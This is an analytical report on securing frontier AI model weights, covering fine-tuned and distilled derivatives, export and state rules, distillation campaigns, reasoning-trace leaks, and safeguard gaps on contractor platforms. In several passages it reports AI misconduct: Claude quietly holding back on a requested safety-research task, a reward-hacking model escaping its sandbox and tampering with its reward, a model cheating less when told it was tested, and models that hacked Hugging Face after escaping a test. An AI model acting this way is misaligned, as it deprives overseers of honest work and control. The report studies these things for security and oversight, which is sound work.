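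The rule leaves some doubt about who must guard a version that a customer makes with a small amount of compute, because the customer doesn't count as the provider of a new model, and the original provider neither made the version nor had it made on its behalf. If the fine-tuning runs on the original provider's servers, that provider still holds the weights and is the obvious party to protect them. The doubt is more serious when the customer holds a copy on its own hardware.

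### The US export rule on weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required licences to export the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and other later training, and reports that "parameters" meant any value learned during training. A fine-tuned copy clearly qualified. A quantized copy is less clear because its rounded weights aren't exactly the values learned, but excluding it would have let exporters avoid the rule by compressing the file.

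According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule treated models derived from open-weight models differently, exempting them unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would have been 5 × 10²⁵. An adapter trained with little compute would have stayed below the limit even if it gave an open-weight model a dangerous skill. The rule also exempted any model trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model. The EU Code has a similar exemption for weaker versions, but it compares capability instead of compute.

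Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule remains legally in effect, though unenforced, until Commerce finishes rescinding it. Miller Chevalier, a law firm, reported in mid-2026 that Commerce had not formally rescinded the rule, although people often describe it as withdrawn.

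Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the June 2026 order against Anthropic was apparently the first to control AI models as such, rather than their weights or source code, and that it treated remote access as an export. The bureau had taken the opposite view of remote access in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Only a rule on weights bears directly on theft, because it applies to the file wherever it goes, whereas an order on access applies to the service, which a thief doesn't use.

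### Which test suits protection against theft

Legal responsibility has to pass to someone else at some point, because it would be unfair to hold a developer liable forever for whatever strangers build on its work. A compute limit is a crude but tolerable way to decide when somebody else has contributed enough to take over that responsibility. Security doesn't require such a transfer, because two companies can both have a duty to guard versions of the same weights, and each can protect only the files it holds.

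As with checkpoints, protecting a harmless version unnecessarily does far less harm than leaving out a dangerous one. This favours covering, by default, every version descended from the first checkpoint worth protecting. The rule should explicitly include adapters and merges, because a developer could otherwise argue that they aren't copies. It also applies as soon as a file exists, so protection doesn't have to wait for a capability test.

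Capability is better suited to deciding when protection can end. A developer could lift the stricter controls on a version after showing that it adds nothing dangerous to what the public can already download. The developer would have to test the version with external safeguards switched off, account for refusals, and test each dangerous field separately. It would also have to consider what a thief could recover or build by combining the version with other files. The gibberish model and most small experiments would pass easily, but a 4-bit copy of the latest model would not.

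Investigators can use the distance between two models' weights as one of several technical clues that an unknown file came from a particular model. Neither this distance nor descent from weights can identify a model trained only on another model's answers.

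## Distilled models, which inherit capabilities but not weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from its own pretrained weights can pass only the capability test out of the five tests of sameness.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The trainer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, records the teacher's answers and usually throws out the wrong ones. At each position in the remaining text, the student gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring those probabilities closer to the teacher's.

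The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. A trainer who can see all of the teacher's probabilities can use this loss at each position:

*L*(full) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln( *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) )

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability that the teacher gives to token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's probability for the same token, and Σ adds up the results for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. A trainer who can see only the teacher's text uses a simpler loss:

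*L*(text) = −ln *q*(*y*)

where *y* is the token that the teacher actually wrote.

Suppose the text so far is "The patient has a". The teacher gives "fever" a probability of 0.7, "cough" 0.2 and "rash" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The full loss is about 0.085. The text loss is 0.69 if the teacher writes "fever", 1.20 if it writes "cough" and 1.61 if it writes "rash". Over many answers the text loss averages 0.887, which is the full loss plus 0.802. The 0.802 measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and the student can't change it. So training on enough sampled text pushes the student in the same direction as training on the full probabilities, but with more noise.

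Distilling from a model's full output probabilities usually requires its weights or deep access, although some APIs show probabilities for the few most likely tokens. This method is also simplest when both models have the same vocabulary. Distilling from sampled text requires only query access and works with any student model. Hiding a model's probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

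### How much capability passes over

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, along with six smaller models distilled from it. It made the smaller models by fine-tuning open models on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of which showed worked reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of these models solved on a single attempt.

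| Model | Parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student based on Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student based on Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student based on Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
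| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning and no teacher | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 87% to 91% of its teacher's scores with less than 5% of the parameters. The Qwen model it was built on already had some of that skill, so the last row is a better comparison for judging what distillation added. It shows the same base model after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning and no teacher, and its scores were much lower.

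Distillation can also work with very little data. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, to which they needed only query access. After about seven processor-hours of training, the Qwen model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8, though 30 problems is a small sample.

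A student can pick up traits that don't appear in its training text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, a small OpenAI model, named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. It mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, because it depends on both starting from the same or very similar weights.

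Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was fragile even with a shared base. In one test, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best adapter size, but reached only 12.9% when the researchers removed the model's standard opening instruction before asking. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Hidden traits are therefore mainly a concern, and perhaps a small one, for developers that distil their own models, which often share a base.

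Ordinary capabilities spread more easily between unrelated models, and they can spread beyond the subjects in the training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in-house research in which a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even though the training transcripts contained little about either. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer to the student. Anthropic attributes the student's ability in these areas to the general reasoning it acquires, which helps with nearly every task.

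### When a developer distils its own flagship

Frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The developer holds the distilled model's weights, so it can protect them as it protects any others. It may choose weaker protection, as Anthropic does for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, which may or may not be a distilled model.

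Weaker protection is reasonable if the student falls well short of the teacher in every dangerous field, or if it adds nothing to what a thief could download anyway, which is also the idea behind the EU Code's exemption for weaker models. Small size alone does not justify weaker protection, as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student shows. A thief could also train the student further. A student that does poorly on a hacking test might do much better after some reinforcement learning, so the developer should test it after that kind of training too.

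Small models are easier to steal because limits on outgoing data do less to protect them. At 4 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB. An intruder sending out one megabyte per second would need about four and a half hours to copy it, compared with almost six days for the trillion-parameter example.

In-house distillation also leaves behind a file of the teacher's answers. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, the text would take up about 16 GB, roughly as much as the compressed student. Anyone who took that file could train their own student without querying the teacher. The file contains no weights, so a register of weights would omit it, and a developer should protect it separately.

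### Distillation through the product

When an outsider distils a model by querying it, the developer's claim about who can access its weights can still be true, but it gives no information about the loss. For example, the contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission took no weights, but ai.rud.is reports that they had access to the model for about two weeks. thezvi considers distillation by far the most worrying possible use of that access, though there is no public evidence that they distilled the model.

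In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which got Claude to write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to each request. Alibaba then trained its Qwen models on the transcripts. Moonshot forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data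 vendors, so banning its accounts would not have cut off its supply.

Anthropic is the only source for these counts, and it has a commercial interest in the subject and a political one, since it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls. It does describe specific evidence, such as request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. More importantly, the counts measure effort rather than how much a student model learned. Zhipu, another of the seven, used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges over ten days to clean up transcripts it had already collected. Still, Anthropic found in its own experiments that fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected can produce significant gains.

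Zhipu also tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, but gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Restricting who can query a model therefore seems to protect against distillation, but not against theft of the weights.

### What Anthropic counts as a successful attack

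As quoted by thezvi, the August 2026 Risk Report defines a distillation attack as "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train a separate model. The definition also requires the attacker to get around controls such as regional restrictions and break Anthropic's usage policy. According to ai.rud.is, an attack counts as successful if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, offensive hacking or biology.

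This measure is better than a count of exchanges because it requires a real improvement, but its volume requirement is harder to justify. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large gain from a tenth of the required 10,000 transcripts. For a large campaign, 10,000 is trivial. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have passed that number in about five minutes, if one exchange counts as one transcript.

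Anthropic's defences make the transcripts less useful for training a student model. Claude's customers see a summary of its reasoning, and for Fable 5 a smaller model also shortens the remarks Claude makes between tool calls. Anthropic tested these measures by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. With the defences, distillation clearly improved the models less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to bypass them.

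*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) objects that most tests of such defences measure the student immediately after distillation, whereas a real attacker would keep training it. Some defences that looked effective at first failed after the student was trained further with reinforcement learning. If Anthropic measured its students straight after fine-tuning, its results may be too optimistic for the same reason.

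### How OpenAI's reasoning traces leaked

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI withholds the raw traces from API users, but in October 2026 the security firm Xint disclosed a way to extract them, which it called "compaction smuggling" (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). Compaction condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), the flaw let researchers move traces from one model to another, which could make distilling a rival cheaper.

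Other people appear to have already been extracting OpenAI's reasoning traces for training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes activity going back to early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database. This does not contradict OpenAI's 2023 statement about who held its weights.

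In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented protecting exact reasoning traces as important for cyber safety. In its experiments, as summarised in O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), student models trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on high-level summaries, even after some light reinforcement learning. OpenAI also reduced the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning, from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra in an internal test.

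However, Javaheri and colleagues found that data easily available from current APIs can improve a student model's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces do. The two results are compatible because a high-level summary may leave out too much, while an attacker who can piece together an approximate trace may not need the original. Fixing the leaks should therefore raise the cost of distillation, but anyone who can buy enough useful answers can probably still do it.

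### The RAISE Act's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act originally counted some distilled models as frontier models. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a distilled model qualified if its own training compute cost more than $5 million and the larger model it was distilled from had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The text defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

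This clause would have applied mainly to large companies' own student models. The act imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, so a start-up that distilled Claude for $6 million would have been exempt. A student of a student would also have been exempt, because the teacher had to qualify through its own training compute. A company could also have argued that a student with 87% of its teacher's score was not "similar or equivalent".

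The amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause, as the law firm Cooley confirms in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the whole original article and replaced it with one that defines frontier models only by training compute, as California does.

A student can still qualify if its own training used more than 10²⁶ operations. But the teacher's training doesn't seem to count, since the new definition includes only the original training run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". A student that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 10²⁴ for distillation, from a teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁶, would not be a frontier model in New York, although it would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A helpful-only version fine-tuned from the same teacher would be covered, even if it were no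 more dangerous than the student.

The amending bill also adopted California's condition that a theft of weights is reportable only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

### Should an access claim cover distilled models?

The case for including distilled models is that a student model with most of its teacher's dangerous skills and none of its safeguards could do much of the same damage as a stolen copy. A developer's claim that hardly anyone can access its most capable model's weights may well give readers too much confidence if a rival is training on 151 million of that model's answers.

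A developer can't control who reads the weights of a model that Alibaba trained, and two-party approval in San Francisco has no effect on them. If "our weights" included models that outsiders distilled from the developer's, the claim would become false whenever a distillation campaign succeeded, however well the developer guarded its own files. It would also be hard to say which models the claim covered, because the web contains so many AI-written answers that most new models have probably learned a little from another developer's model.

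Treating outputs like weights also has drawbacks for customers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning traces and need them to notice when an autonomous agent is going wrong. Congress is instead considering a separate category, "model extraction". The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, reports that a House committee unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which targets it. The think tank supports the bill but finds its definition of model extraction too broad, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which developers write themselves.

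It is better to classify distilled models by who holds the student's weights. A developer should explicitly include its own distilled models in its access claim, because a rule based on descent from the flagship would miss them. Students trained by outsiders belong in a separate statement about extraction through the product. There, the developer could report which models it defends against distillation, how much a student still gains from the transcripts after reinforcement learning, and how many large campaigns it has detected.

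## Internal versions with safeguards removed for research and testing

Developers keep versions of the models they sell with some or all of the safeguards removed. A helpful-only version has its own weights. Classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, so a developer can switch them off by changing a setting, without changing the model's weights. A register of weights would therefore include a helpful-only version, but it wouldn't show which copies the developer was running without classifiers.

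### Why developers make more dangerous versions

Testers use helpful-only versions because a refusal doesn't show them what a model knows. Refusals can also obstruct safety research. thezvi recounts that Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude improved existing methods but held back from inventing new ones, and staff noticed only three days later, when they read its notebook. thezvi sympathizes somewhat with Claude because the work could be misused, but thinks it should have refused openly.

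Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which the researchers could not have tested without building a model that had it.

In 2026 Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing the task. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own training environments that allowed such cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated test environment), attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several public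 models, and none behaved as badly. This comparison requires the model's weights from before and after the extra training.

The reward-seeking version of Opus 4.8 described in the August 2026 Risk Report cheated less when researchers told it they were testing for cheating. Researchers have to run a model like this many times under different conditions, so they have a reason to keep its weights for a while.

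Anthropic also uses these models in its argument that its ordinary models are safe. In Claim 3.2 of the report, it argues from its experience with deliberately bad training that severe, widespread misalignment is somewhat unlikely to have gone unnoticed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post on the report, describes part of the reasoning: models trained this way misbehaved in obvious ways. The post treats this claim as weak by itself. Researchers who set out to produce bad behaviour may well get a cruder kind than training produces by accident.

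A thief has little reason to prefer a model that cheats and attacks things unprompted, since an ordinary version without refusals would be more useful. The greater danger is that someone at the company mistakenly loads the wrong checkpoint and uses it as a coding agent. Clear labels and separate storage reduce that risk, but the model still needs the same protection against theft as the product's weights.

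### Which work needs the weights

| Work | What it typically needs | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability tests and red-teaming | Queries | Refusals, classifiers or both removed |
| Training a model to misbehave | Permission to start a training job from a checkpoint | Depends on the experiment |
| Interpretability | Internal activations and often gradients | Usually irrelevant |
| Paid rating of answers | Queries, often to unreleased versions | Depends on the task |

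Red-teamers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model by writing prompts and reading its answers. The weights can therefore stay on a guarded server, even if that version of the model has no safeguards.

To study how a model arrives at its answers, interpretability researchers record its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text), alter some of them and see how the output changes. They often also need gradients to trace which activations caused an answer. Ordinary serving software returns only text, so they usually do this work on research machines with the weights loaded in memory.

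The volume of data is another reason to work next to the weights. Suppose each layer of a model passes on 16,384 numbers (its activations) per token, at 2 bytes each, or about 33 KB per token. A sparse autoencoder, a common technique that learns to break activations down into more meaningful parts, might need activations from a billion tokens. For one layer, that comes to 33 TB, over 16 times the size of the trillion-parameter example model's weights. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to stop the theft of weights would also stop a researcher from exporting these activations.

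Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2025 how much it can help to have deeper access to a model. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the weights, because the fourth team also lacked the training data.

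Researchers can run experiments on weights loaded into a machine's memory without being able to copy them. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools "without direct access to model weights". With such a tool, a researcher submits an experiment, and the tool runs it on the machine that holds the weights and returns only the results. This works well for standard measurements, but it is harder for new methods where researchers want to change the code that runs the model, because code that can read every weight can also write them to a file.

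### The classifier gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgements in training. Anthropic hires many of these raters through outside vendors.

In May 2025, Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers. Vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable weapon makers it worries about.

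The cause was a setting attached to each request that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so the gap produced no alerts or records to review.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

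The review is reassuring about ordinary raters but less so about red-teamers. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would also have given them a ready excuse to ask about pathogens. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378, finding no bad ones among them is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 34 bad ones in the 378. Sonnet 5 may also have missed some harmful conversations.

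Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. As ai.rud.is summarises the argument, serious help with a bioweapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But the figures work out to an average of 2,660 exchanges per person, and someone could have spread a project over many short conversations. The small number of transcripts outside red-teaming that raised suspicion is stronger evidence for Anthropic's view.

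Anthropic had published its February 2026 Risk Report while the gap was still open, without considering the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August it changed its estimate of February's risk from chemical and biological weapons of known types from "very low" to "low". (The August report also raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", but because of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.)

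Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right concern. If someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would consider it quite likely that they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover rather than a clever prompt.

### How contractors reached Mythos Preview

The other incident happened on the same platforms. In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip and confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform. They had obtained an API key, a secret code that authorises queries, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in its system card of 7 April as its most capable model to date.

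The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and fixed the flaw the same day. It reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk low. The contractors did not reach any weights, customer data or core company networks.

The 90 minutes measure only how quickly Anthropic reacted to the tip. Its own monitoring had not raised the alarm in the weeks before. A developer can limit the damage from a leaked key by restricting each key to the models and tasks its holder needs.

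Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* relays a Bloomberg report that may describe the same incident as the Risk Report, since both mention a vendor environment. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. A member of the group reportedly using the model gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

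### Which claims held

People who hear that contractors reached an unreleased model might conclude that Anthropic's claims about its weights were false. They were not, because three separate claims were at stake:

| Claim | Classifier gap | API key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few people can reach the weights | Held | Held |
| Only authorised people can query the model | Held | Failed |
| Safeguards cover every version in use | Failed | Failed |

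Unlike the contractors with the API key, the raters in the classifier gap were authorised to use the models. Both groups only sent queries, so Anthropic could stop them by changing a setting or revoking a key.

This is only weak evidence that the weight controls are strong, because nobody in either incident is known to have tried to get from the platforms to the weight files. Requiring two people to approve weight access does not restrict a contractor who sends prompts.

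For some kinds of harm, the difference between querying a model and having its weights matters less. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only a few weeks of good answers. But even without classifiers, the versions served to raters presumably still had whatever refusals Anthropic had trained into them.

### What readers could have known

Some of the facts were public before August 2026. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on openness, quotes Anthropic's statement that it trained Claude 4 partly on data from data-labelling services and paid contractors. In October 2024, Anthropic said it might need to adjust safeguards for uses such as safety testing. It planned to compensate for the weaker safeguards by assessing each partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the work.

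From these facts, a careful reader could have asked whether the classifiers ran on contractors' conversations. Vendors did the vetting, and many did it poorly, but the published plan would have suggested that Anthropic had vetted anyone exempt from them. Knowing that Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard would not have helped the reader either, because that standard is about weights.

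Readers could not have worked out how large the exemption was or how long it lasted. Anthropic itself had overlooked the exemption when it wrote the February report. A developer could make such gaps easier to find by listing the groups whose traffic is exempt from each safeguard and roughly how many people are in each group. The developer could leave out vendors' names, which might otherwise show attackers whom to target.

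Outside review has not filled this gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of that section, based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The contractor incidents are in a different section, on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed.

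### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

OpenAI has publicly described making versions of its models without safeguards. In its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, it said it had custom-trained helpful-only versions for capability tests. The same year, it fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what others could do with it after release. In another 2025 study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models, including some that had never had safety training, on bad advice and found that the misbehaviour spread to unrelated subjects.

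These publications show that such versions exist and what researchers learned from them, but not how many OpenAI keeps, where it stores them or how many people can query them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI also reported on 21 July 2026 that the models that hacked Hugging Face had first escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

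Google DeepMind has said more about internal use in general than about particular versions. In September 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A helpful-only version that a dozen testers use would probably not count as large-scale.

The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguard failures. Rivals may have had as many failures, since any developer that hires raters through vendors could have a similar gap. Anthropic says it published the incidents partly so that others would check. Its disclosure was incomplete, though. When Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report, the model objected that one of the incidents most informative about alignment had been entirely redacted.

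### Research speed against tighter control

Researchers have good reasons to resist tighter controls. Interpretability work involves many small experiments that each depend on the last, so even short waits add up. If 300 researchers each lost 20 minutes a day to approvals, the company would lose 100 hours of work a day, some of it safety research. That is equal to the work of about 12 full-time staff.

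From early April 2026, Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers paused model training to work on safeguards and security. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

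Blocking outgoing traffic suits research well, because researchers can still load weights and run experiments inside the cluster. They can also develop methods on models that aren't worth stealing. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools for its downloadable Gemma 2 models. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a frontier model, so researchers eventually need the frontier model's weights.

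Monitoring queries slows research less than requiring approvals, but it works only if it covers enough of the queries. As of July, Anthropic's monitors sampled 0.2% of internal API traffic that involved tools and came from outside the common coding-agent software. If someone sent 100 such requests to a research version, the monitors had about an 18% chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of sampling at least one. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had expanded monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

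Anthropic could have kept logging what the classifiers flagged while letting the answers through, and raters could have worked just as fast, so the classifier gap did not come from a trade-off between speed and safety. Exemptions could also expire unless someone renews them, as access to weights already does at Anthropic. With a 30-day limit, someone would have had to decide about eleven times whether 50,000 contractors should keep using the models without the classifiers.

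## Copies held by cloud companies and commercial partners

A developer that sells its model through another company's cloud usually has to let that company hold a copy of the weights. The developer's approval rules then cover only some of the ways to access the weights, because the cloud company's staff run the building, the servers and often the accounts.

### How a model reaches someone else's machines

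Many businesses already keep their data with Amazon, Google or Microsoft and prefer to use AI models there too. Amazon sells this access through its Bedrock service. According to Amazon's documentation, the developer delivers the model to Amazon, which copies it into a "model deployment account". Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, one per developer in each region. The developer can't enter the account, so it can't read customers' prompts or log in to see who has accessed its weights.

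Control over a hosted copy has three parts. Whoever controls the account can start machines and open stored files, whoever controls the hardware can physically reach the servers, and whoever controls the encryption keys decides which machines can decrypt the stored weights. A developer can keep the keys and withdraw them later, but a server has to decrypt the weights to answer queries. Withdrawing a key therefore stops new servers from loading the model but doesn't affect copies that have already been decrypted.

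| Arrangement | Account | Hardware | Where the weights are decrypted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer rents servers and runs the model itself | Developer | Cloud company | Cloud company's servers |
| Cloud company runs the model as its own service | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company's servers |
| Customer runs the model on site | Usually the customer | Customer | Customer's servers |
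| Reseller only forwards queries | Developer | Developer or its cloud company | Wherever the developer runs the model |

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, separately from OpenAI's own services, and an agreement announced in October 2025 gave it rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Google offers Gemini models to run in customers' own data centres and relies on specialised processors to keep customers from reading the weights.

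### What the cloud companies say about their staff

Amazon makes the strongest public statement about staff access. It says that Nitro, the system underlying its modern servers, gives Amazon staff no way to log in to a customer's machine or read its memory, even for maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine the claim.

Nitro protects whoever rents the machine from the people who operate it, so Anthropic gets that protection if it rents a server and runs Claude on it. In Bedrock, however, the account belongs to an Amazon team, so Nitro alone doesn't show that nobody at Amazon can reach the weights. Amazon claims that its staff have no access to Mantle, its newer software for running models in Bedrock, but presents this mainly as protection for customers' prompts and answers.

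Google says its internal systems run only software that has been through review, which makes it harder for one engineer to secretly run a program that copies data. It also offers customers logs of its staff's access to their content. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or reject an engineer's request to see their data.

All these promises are made to customers, and a developer that supplies a model is not an ordinary customer. Its contract with the cloud company would show what protection its weights get, but such contracts are confidential. When a critic asked about Anthropic's arrangements, Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

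### Habryka's argument

That critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would offer Claude, he published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.) He started from the principle that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. His argument has four premises:

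1. Anthropic promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, including any at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Anthropic sends weights that need ASL-3 protection to many ordinary data centres belonging to those companies.
3. With a senior executive's backing, an espionage team at one of them could get almost unlimited physical access to the servers.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

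Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy. He mainly wanted to establish whether the policy constrained the company at all, and he did not think hosting Claude this way was especially reckless.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promises ASL-3 protection against attackers that include corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that the cloud companies don't belong among the ten or so well-resourced non-state groups that the policy excludes, partly because their teams wouldn't need to build new attacks on undiscovered software flaws. But the exclusion depends on a group's capabilities, and Google employs a well-known team, Project Zero, to find undiscovered flaws. His argument about the number of groups is better, because a list that included Amazon and Google would probably have to include many other organisations. Anthropic's staff did not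 rely on this exclusion in their replies.

Habryka inferred where the weights were stored from the long lists of cloud regions where customers can use Claude. This probably overstates the number of sites, because Amazon can forward a request from one region to another. The inference was weaker still for Microsoft because, according to Anthropic's documentation for the initial preview, Claude ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure, with Microsoft providing access and billing. Anthropic had also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, so that infrastructure could later include Microsoft's servers. Still, the argument requires only that one ordinary Amazon or Google data centre has a copy, and Amazon's published design for Bedrock makes that hard to doubt.

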